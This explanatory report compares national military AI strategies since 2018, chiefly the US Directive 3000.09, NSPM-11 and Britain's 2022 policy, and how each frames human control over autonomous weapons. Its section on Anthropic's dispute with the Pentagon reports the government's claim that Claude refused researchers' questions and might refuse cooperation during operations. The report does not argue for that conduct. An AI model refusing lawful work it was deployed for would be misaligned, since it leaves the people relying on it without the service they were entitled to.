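# National military AI strategies and human oversight: a comparison of published plans since 2018

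## What a military AI strategy is and how it describes human control

A military AI strategy is a government document about how a country's armed forces intend to adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The planned uses range from sorting satellite images and planning the supply of spare parts to picking targets to attack. Many governments have published such strategies since 2018, and most include a passage on the role people must keep in decisions to use force. These passages are short and similar. Much of their practical effect depends on the type of document they appear in, because only some types are binding on the people who build and fire weapons.

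### Strategies, principles, directives, doctrine and law

A military AI strategy states a ministry's aims. Officers and companies can learn from it where money is likely to go, but it gives them no orders, and the ministry can replace it. An early example is the French armed forces ministry's report of September 2019, *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence*. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report as arguing that a force without AI would miss a major technological turning point and lose its operational advantage. Japan's defence ministry replaced its own policy on 27 November 2026 with a new Defence AI Vision, which The Straits Times covered in *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The vision revises a basic policy that dates only from 2024, according to UA.News' *Japan publishes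 AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*, which relays The Japan Times.

Statements of ethical principles are shorter and more general. On 21 February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for the department's AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Principles this broad are hard to enforce on their own, but they gain force when a binding order refers to them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is such an order and requires any AI in the weapons it covers to be consistent with the five principles. NATO adopted its own principles in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. Since the alliance works by consensus, all its members must agree to any change.

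A directive is an order within a ministry. Directive 3000.09 applies to the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other part of the Department of Defense. It does not apply to other governments, and it affects manufacturers only through what the department agrees to buy. The 2023 version replaced one from November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the new version without needing a vote in Congress.

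A president can also order a rewrite of the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. Under a standard closing clause, it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Congress does not have to approve changes to the directive, but it must be notified of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, by statute, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give the reasons, and must also notify Congress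 of waivers.

Doctrine is official guidance on how forces conduct operations, including how a staff finds and ranks targets. Commanders are expected to follow it with judgement, and the armed forces revise it themselves. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and foresaw a larger role for AI in choosing targets. The source used here is a secondhand account from the Russian outlet Life.ru, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) (roughly, "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars"). If that account is accurate, a targeting officer's work can change considerably without any change to Directive 3000.09.

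Law is the hardest of these to change. A statute binds a defence ministry until the legislature amends it, so supporters of tighter limits in Washington want some of the directive's content in an act of Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, but panel approval is only an early step towards law. Treaties bind the states that join them, while customary international law binds every state. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave a group of experts two more years to work on an instrument whose legal form is still undecided.

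International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, and national plans regularly invoke three of its rules:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
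- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible steps to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

All three call for judgements about a particular place and time. The legal review of new weapons is a separate duty that arises before a weapon enters service.

### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

In the most widely cited definition, from Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Israeli Harpy is a simple example. From the early 1990s it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The crew decides to launch it, and the weapon finds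 the particular radar. The definition depends on who or what selects the target, so a weapon can meet it without modern AI.

A decision-support system leaves the attack to people. For example, a program might read radar data and satellite images, mark twelve vehicles as probable rocket launchers, rank them by threat and show the list to an officer, who can accept an entry, reject it or ask for another look. The program doesn't release any weapons, but it may still influence the outcome, as may software that does much less. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that only merges sensor data into one common picture for commanders, without making recommendations. That system also influences their decisions, although the researchers acknowledge that so does every other piece of information a commander reads.

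Rules written for weapons may not cover such software. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems." On a plain reading, a targeting program on a server at headquarters falls under the last exemption. A new munition that selects a single tank by itself generally needs senior officials' approval before development and again before it enters service, while a program that proposes hundreds of tanks a day as targets, each for an officer to approve, needs neither of these senior approvals under this directive.

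*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), argues for closing the gap by widening the definition of a weapon system, so that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets counts as one in its own right. It is hard to know where such a definition should stop, because the remark by Hepworth and colleagues about information in general would apply equally to a digital map. Just Security's contributor makes a more modest request, that the Pentagon specify which systems belong in which category, including AI agents that draw up courses of action for commanders.

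The 2023 directive makes the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for guidance on testing AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The gap is therefore narrower than some accounts suggest, including NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which states that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The directive does not cover AI outside weapons. Humanitarian law still binds an officer who uses such software to approve a strike, and the five principles of 2020 still apply, but the software is exempt from the directive's requirements for realistic trials and high-level approval. This exemption matters more because officers do not always check the list carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, means that a person can keep approving every strike when the software is in effect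 making the choice. Japan's new Vision warns against such blind acceptance of AI recommendations.

### One strike, from detection to attack

Most discussions of human control describe a loop of decisions, with a person in it, on it or out of it. A single strike illustrates the difference. A surveillance drone films a vehicle under some trees. Software compares the image with those it has learned from, labels the vehicle a rocket launcher and tracks its movement. A person or a machine must then select the launcher as a target before a munition flies to it and explodes. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

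With a human in the loop, the chain stops at target selection until an officer approves the attack. The officer studies the image, looks for a house or a road with civilian traffic nearby, and approves an attack on this launcher. Afterwards the munition may well steer itself. The Congressional Research Service includes "fire and forget" missiles in this group because a person chose the target, even though nobody guides the missile in flight. The Pentagon calls these weapons semi-autonomous.

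With a human on the loop, the system selects the launcher and starts the attack by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. If the operator fails to act, because they are distracted or have only four seconds to react, the system strikes, whereas a system of the previous kind would hold its fire. Militaries accept this risk most readily where waiting is dangerous. For instance, Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles and other objects in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

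When a human is out of the loop, a person acts only at the beginning. A commander decides what kind of object the munition may attack, over what area and for how long, and then launches it. An hour later, the munition finds an enemy launcher and destroys it. The commander may not know in advance which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when and where. "Out of the loop" refers only to the choice of the individual target, since people still decide whether to use the weapon and within what limits. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy calls for human judgement of this broader sort and does not require manual control.

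Some weapons fit more than one category. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, with an "operator on the loop." But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The two descriptions differ only in operating procedure, which a commander can change much faster than an engineer can change the hardware.

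The boundary can also shift during an attack. Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical example published by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the group, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected those targets. The directive does not specify how tightly bound a group must be.

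### The main documents, 2018 to 2026

Gray and Ertan (2021) surveyed NATO members in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* and found dedicated defence AI strategies only in France and the United States as of January 2021. Most of the documents below were published later.

| Date | Issued by | Document |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | United States | White paper on human-machine interaction in autonomous weapons |
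| February 2019 | United States | Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense AI Strategy |
| September 2019 | France | Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence |
| February 2020 | United States | Department of Defense AI Ethical Principles |
| October 2021 | NATO | AI strategy, with Principles of Responsible Use |
| 2022 | Israel | Israel Defense Forces (IDF) AI strategy |
| 2022 | Australia | Army Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy, version 2.0 |
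| June 2022 | Britain | Defence AI Strategy; Ambitious, Safe, Responsible |
| January 2023 | United States | Directive 3000.09, reissued |
| November 2023 | United States and endorsing states | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy |
| 2024 | Japan | Basic policy on the use of AI |
| July 2024 | NATO | Revised principles |
| November 2024 | Britain | Joint Service Publication 936, version 1.1 |
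| January 2026 | United States | AI strategy for the Department of War |
| June 2026 | United States | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 |
| November 2026 | Japan | Defence AI Vision |

### How much outsiders can read

These texts vary in how much the public can read. The Pentagon cleared Directive 3000.09 for public release, but released only a summary of its 2018 strategy. Memorandum 11 is on the White House website, but it provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, and outside readers cannot tell whether the annex qualifies the public part. Other policies are known only through officials' remarks or through journalists who have seen internal papers, as with the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described. This makes comparisons between countries uneven, because a government that publishes little may have strict internal rules or none.

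A government can publish a rule in full without disclosing how it applies it. After the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. For China, the uncertainty extends to the weapons themselves. Grantland and colleagues quote a Brookings Institution assessment that nobody can judge with high confidence whether China has fielded systems with greater autonomy, or how mature they are.

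Battlefield evidence does not settle such questions either. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

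## The United States: appropriate levels of human judgement

American policy on human control of weapons rests on one sentence in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department first issued that sentence in November 2012 and changed only one word, "shall" to "will", when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A weapon that selects its own targets, without a person approving each attack, can enter service once senior officials have approved it, and several kinds are exempt from that review.

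Since 2018 the Pentagon has published strategies and principles alongside its sentence calling for "appropriate levels of human judgement", and in 2026 it was ordered to field AI faster. No published document has replaced that sentence so far.

### From the 2018 strategy to the 2022 pathway

The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and released only a summary, in February 2019. The strategy's main aim was to move AI from scattered pilot projects into use across the forces, with a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as the focal point. On human control, the summary stated the department's intentions to use AI to support service members rather than replace them, and to set out principles for using it lawfully and ethically. The 2012 directive and its approval procedure for autonomous weapons stayed in force.

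The Secretary of Defense issued the five principles in a memorandum in February 2020, and the Department of Defense reprinted them in the 2023 directive. "Responsible" means that personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. This principle extends the directive's word "appropriate" to all of the department's AI, including software that only proposes targets. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the people concerned understand the technology and can audit its data and methods. "Reliable" AI has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life. "Governable" means that the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior."

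None of the five principles requires a person to approve an attack, though the fifth might restrict some weapons. Nobody can switch off a munition that is searching for targets beyond radio range, so it would satisfy the fifth principle only if its own software could detect a fault and abort the attack.

In June 2022 the Department of Defense published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned named offices tasks for applying the principles, from governance and testing to staff training. The pathway is a plan, but in January 2023 the new directive required AI in weapons to be consistent with it. The department also told its research chief and its chief digital and AI officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles and the pathway into practice. It seems that weapon designers had to comply with the principles while the department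 was still working out how to test for compliance.

### Directive 3000.09, step by step

Developers first have to classify a weapon, and the classification depends on who selects the target. A hypothetical munition that circles over an area for an hour, looking for rocket launchers, is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one launcher or a particular group of them. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any launcher of a certain model inside a ten-kilometre square, because under the directive's glossary, choosing "a general class of targets", such as a model of tank, does not count as selecting a target. An override button does not change the class, since a supervised weapon counts as autonomous as long as it can select and attack targets without further input. A weapon with two modes also counts as autonomous if one of them is.

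The developers then check whether the directive applies at all. Besides the cyber tools, unarmed platforms and non-weapon systems already mentioned, it leaves out mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Among the weapons it does cover, four kinds skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed platforms from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle;
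- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example some forms of electronic attack.

The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel targets", which means equipment. A gun that guarded a base by selecting and shooting people would need the senior review even with an operator watching. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles, which is not in the 2012 text, is harder to justify as a way to protect lives, because it lets a supervised weapon defend a boat with nobody aboard. An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary procurement approval, legal review and testing, and the Department of Defense wants the reason for the exemption recorded in writing before development and again before fielding.

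The circling munition fits none of the four exempt categories, so it needs approval before formal development. That stage begins at a procurement decision called Milestone B for large programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. Three officials must agree: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The designs and plans they review must show that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement when the weapon is used as the forces expect. The weapon must be designed to keep each attack within the time and area they intend or, if it cannot, to break off or ask an operator for input. The officials also check how the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, whether a test plan exists, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

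For approval to field the weapon, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief, and the three officials review results. These must show that the screens, controls, training and doctrine allow people to exercise appropriate judgement in practice. The makers must be able to reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, someone must monitor for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures, and the lawyers must have finished their review. "Fielding" means operational use, so a unit can try the weapon in exercises and experiments before this approval, but a prototype sent on real operations needs it.

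An approval covers the weapon only as officials reviewed it. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change enough to fall outside that approval, the weapon must go through both reviews again. Approval to attack launchers in open desert would probably not cover supply trucks in a town, but the directive does not define how much change requires new reviews. A working group drawn from the policy, legal, testing and technical offices and the Joint Staff advises in doubtful cases. Commanders in the field need the same senior approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions do not cover.

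The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need", and any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request the waiver. The waiver clause applies only to the reviews. The policy requiring appropriate levels of human judgement is in a separate paragraph, so a weapon must still meet it when the reviews are waived, but the senior officials who would normally verify this need not have done so.

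| Point | November 2012 edition | January 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves before development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman |
| Who approves before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
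| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| What testing and training should achieve | "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link | Must not select new targets by itself | No such sentence |
| Waiver | Everything except the legal review | No exception in the waiver clause |

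Two of these changes look like loosening but may matter less than they seem. In 2012 the Department of Defense told designers directly that a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone must not start choosing targets when communications fail. Under the 2023 text, a drone built to do so counts as having an autonomous mode and needs both senior reviews, which largely preserves the rule. The 2023 edition also drops the exception for legal review, but another paragraph requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

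The change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" concedes that the systems' behaviour cannot be guaranteed, which engineers would say of any complex system. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department adds that this does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never attacking anything.

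### The strategies of November 2023 and January 2026

Ten months after the directive, the Pentagon released its Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy, which replaced the 2018 AI strategy and, unlike it, was published in full. The new strategy deals mostly with data quality and how quickly commanders can act on data, and its intended results include faster kill chains. It did not change the directive, the principles or the 2022 pathway.

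The strategy of January 2026, a public memorandum from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, puts more emphasis on speed. It calls for an "AI-first" force and orders that contracts for AI services include standard wording permitting "any lawful use". A supplier that accepts this wording gives up the right to set its own limits on how the military uses its model. The clause does not address human involvement, and it leaves the directive's reviews in place. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and "lawful" covers whatever statutes and the law of war allow. A company that signs therefore has no assurance that a policy it relied on, such as senior review of autonomous weapons, will still exist a year later.

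### The orders and bills of 2026

The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described followed three months later, in April, and remains unpublished. AI would reportedly have a larger role under the doctrine, through software that is not subject to the directive's senior reviews.

In NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June, the president ordered an update to the directive so that the department adopts AI deliberately and its systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities." The White House defines a chain of command as the succession of people through whom authority and control pass. It also requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force, and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors have "little regard" for it. A new directive could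 satisfy the memorandum whether it kept the 2012 sentence or replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment" with wording about command authority.

The memorandum's other instructions are meant to speed up procurement and give the government control over suppliers. Agencies must review their procurement within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors. Contract clauses or other means must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must cancel contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

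The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the aim is to get the most advanced and reliable systems to the armed forces while ensuring responsible use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of professing respect for constitutional rights and privacy law without upholding them. That criticism concerns surveillance more than weapons. For weapons, the commitment to responsible use will have to be judged by the wording of the new directive.

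The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. News reports since then mention no updated directive, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity. The 2023 edition is the latest known version.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Section 917 of the draft would also create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, and the provision appeared only in the Senate's version. The reporting cited here runs to 2 December 2026 and does not include a final text of the act, so it is unclear which of the committee's rules on human judgement will become law.

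The Pentagon has meanwhile started to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he told the troops, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A four-star officer would lead the command. The planning team, Project Agincourt, has one year. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable from a memo of 30 November. The team was to discuss the new authorities with Congress by the end of December and send the president a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

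Sources disagree on whether the command needs a statute. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation by law. The National Law Review holds that the president can establish one under existing powers and notify Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019. In its view, only the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. According to the memo, if Congress passes nothing, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

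None of this suspends Directive 3000.09, which applies to combatant commands and requires testing whatever procurement route a weapon takes. But faster fielding will put pressure on the directive's reviews. Project Agincourt will try a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, and the Army's acting secretary has ordered his service to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. Any of those weapons that selects its own targets and is not exempt must pass two reviews by the same small group of officials. Officials can keep pace by hiring reviewers, reading the exemptions broadly or asking for waivers, and outsiders would have trouble telling which they had chosen.

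### The dispute with Anthropic

The first serious test of the "any lawful use" rule involved Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 it asked to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

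The two sides' public positions on weapons were fairly close. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement." They disagreed about who should hold the department to that position. The directive lets officials approve an autonomous weapon, and they can change the directive. A clause in Anthropic's contract would have been stricter and would have stayed in force even if the directive were rewritten.

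On 27 February, after talks broke down, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a firm out of defence work. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the measures also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military."

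The government's argument is about reliability in combat. In court it pointed to an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, makes a broader case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system leaves commanders uncertain whether the system will work.

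Anthropic argues that the government punished it for a safety policy and for defending that policy in public. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its claims include retaliation against free speech, denial of due process and a decision without support in the record. The company also argued that the department contradicted itself by calling Claude a danger and forbidding contractors to use it, while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

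Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, backed the company in a brief in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it. They also warned that no developer could keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to exclusion. Their point about the order of events is strong, but their forecast about safeguards is more speculative, because a company can also keep its limits and give up defence contracts, as Thayer thinks it should.

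The courts have split over the designation, partly because the government used two statutes. One, in the title of federal law that covers the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under that statute and called the record behind the government's actions "slim". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

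The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one. The majority did not require malice. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026), it reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The department had skipped steps the act requires before an exclusion, but the court treated this as a harmless error. It also concluded that Hegseth had acted because negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's speech. According to Steptoe, the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this act as well.

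The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the ruling as too broad. It asks whether, if the mere ability to influence a product makes its maker a risk, the same applies to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills. The firm advises contractors with a stake in the answer, but the question is fair, since almost every software supplier can alter what it sells.

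Both decisions stand for now. A permanent injunction blocks the first designation and the related orders to agencies, while the Pentagon can use the second to exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted a rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by late November.

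Lawyers' accounts of the two rulings do not suggest that either court considered how much human judgement a weapon needs. The litigation will help decide the narrower question of whether a company can write limits on autonomous weapons into a contract without losing its other defence business. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to use contracts for the opposite purpose.

### The argument over "appropriate"

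The United States gave its fullest official defence of the American formula in a white paper on human-machine interaction, submitted to the talks in Geneva in August 2018. The paper argues that the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise judgement early, when they decide where, when and against what to launch, as well as at the moment of attack. More manual control can also make the outcome worse. A computer aims at an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner can, so requiring manual control of each shot would lead to more deaths aboard a ship without protecting any civilian.

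On this view, the goal is for the weapon to do what its commander intended. The directive's text fits this argument well. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", and the reviews check time limits, boundaries, controls and training against those intentions. By that measure, a remote-controlled drone with a blurred picture and an exhausted operator could do worse than an autonomous weapon confined to a small area of sea.

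Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that "appropriate" has no definition. The directive's glossary has seventeen entries, including "operating state" and "state transition matrix", but none for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The reviews do not define the term either. They require officials to verify that a weapon allows appropriate levels of judgement, but set no minimum for how much an operator must know about a target or how recent that knowledge must be. Two panels could therefore follow the directive and still disagree about a circling munition. One could reject it because its operator never sees the target, while the other could approve it because a commander chose the area with care.

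Officials can answer that the list of checks defines "appropriate" in each case, which is largely true for the machine's behaviour but much less so for the person's judgement. A commander might intend something reckless, such as releasing the munition over a district still full of civilians, and the weapon would pass every test of whether it does what the commander intends. The law of war would still forbid the attack, so the official case ultimately depends on commanders obeying that law and on lawyers advising them well.

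"Appropriate" would not be easy to define. "Meaningful human control", the phrase that many campaigners prefer, still has no agreed meaning after years of negotiation. The Pentagon could, however, show how it applies the word "appropriate" by publishing a few of its review decisions with the technical details removed. It does not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so there are no public examples of what its officials have accepted as appropriate or rejected.

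## Britain, Australia, Canada and NATO: oversight that varies with context

Britain requires people to be involved whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, in whatever way suits the weapon and its use. The Ministry of Defence calls this "context-appropriate human involvement" and has declined to fix one level of control for all systems. Australia, Canada and NATO also leave the level open. Britain has published the most detailed instructions of the four on how staff should choose the level, so its documents best show how such a standard works.

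### The British strategy and policy of June 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence published two documents in full on 15 June 2022. The first, the Defence AI Strategy, deals with the adoption of AI, which the ministry wanted "at pace and scale". AI Standards Hub's *Defence artificial intelligence strategy* reproduces the ministry's vision of being the world's "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size. "Effective" refers to winning battles and working well with allies, and "efficient" to productivity. Trust is supposed to come from safe systems and a clear commitment to lawful and ethical use. Influence means a say in how AI develops worldwide. Computer Weekly's *MoD sets out strategy to develop military AI with private sector* reported at the launch that the ministry planned to do much of this with private companies.

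The rule on weapons is in the companion document, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). This is a statement of policy, with no force of law, and it contains five ethical principles for everything from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identified people must answer for a system's outcomes, and the means by which they control it must be clear.
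- Understanding: people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must actively reduce the risk of unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

In its second principle, the ministry accepts that the level of human control will vary, but calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". In the main text, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It gives two examples of such involvement, "some form of real-time human supervision" and "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The second could mean, for instance, that an officer limits where, when and against what kind of object a weapon may fire.

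The second example makes the rule much more permissive than it first appears. With the circling munition used earlier to illustrate the American reviews, an officer has set the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves the individual target or watches the attack. The policy allows this if the ministry considers those parameters enough human involvement for the context.

The ministry states in an annex that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". A British submission to the United Nations in 2024 defined such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under this definition, a weapon that selects its own targets is not fully autonomous if the ministry has judged the human involvement appropriate and made someone accountable for it. The ministry's statement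 therefore adds little to the rule on human involvement.

The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months on the five principles. It also set up an ethics panel that included Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. The ministry says, however, that the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, Moyes (2022) gave the British campaign's first reaction. He thought it significant that the government still recognised a line that machines should not cross, but said the policy lacked detail.

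A parliamentary question in September 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), also asked how the ministry planned to elaborate on the phrase so that officers would know which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. A House of Lords committee later urged the government to "proceed with caution" on AI in weapons. Ministers promised in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* to work with allies on norms and standards for military AI. The first published instructions came with a 2024 directive.

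### Why the ministry fixed no single level

The ministry, like the American white paper of 2018, uses the example of missile defence, in which a warship may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, automatic air defence systems have been in use for more than 20 years, and Britain operates one called Phalanx. A universal requirement for human approval would either ban these weapons in the situations they were built for or need exceptions from the start.

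The example is persuasive for missile defence, because an incoming missile is easy to tell from a civilian vehicle and the crew have only seconds to respond. Neither reason applies to a munition that searches for trucks behind enemy lines, since a mistake could kill civilians and there may be time to ask an operator. The ministry could have written a stricter rule for attacks on land than for missile defence, but it chose to apply the same open standard to both.

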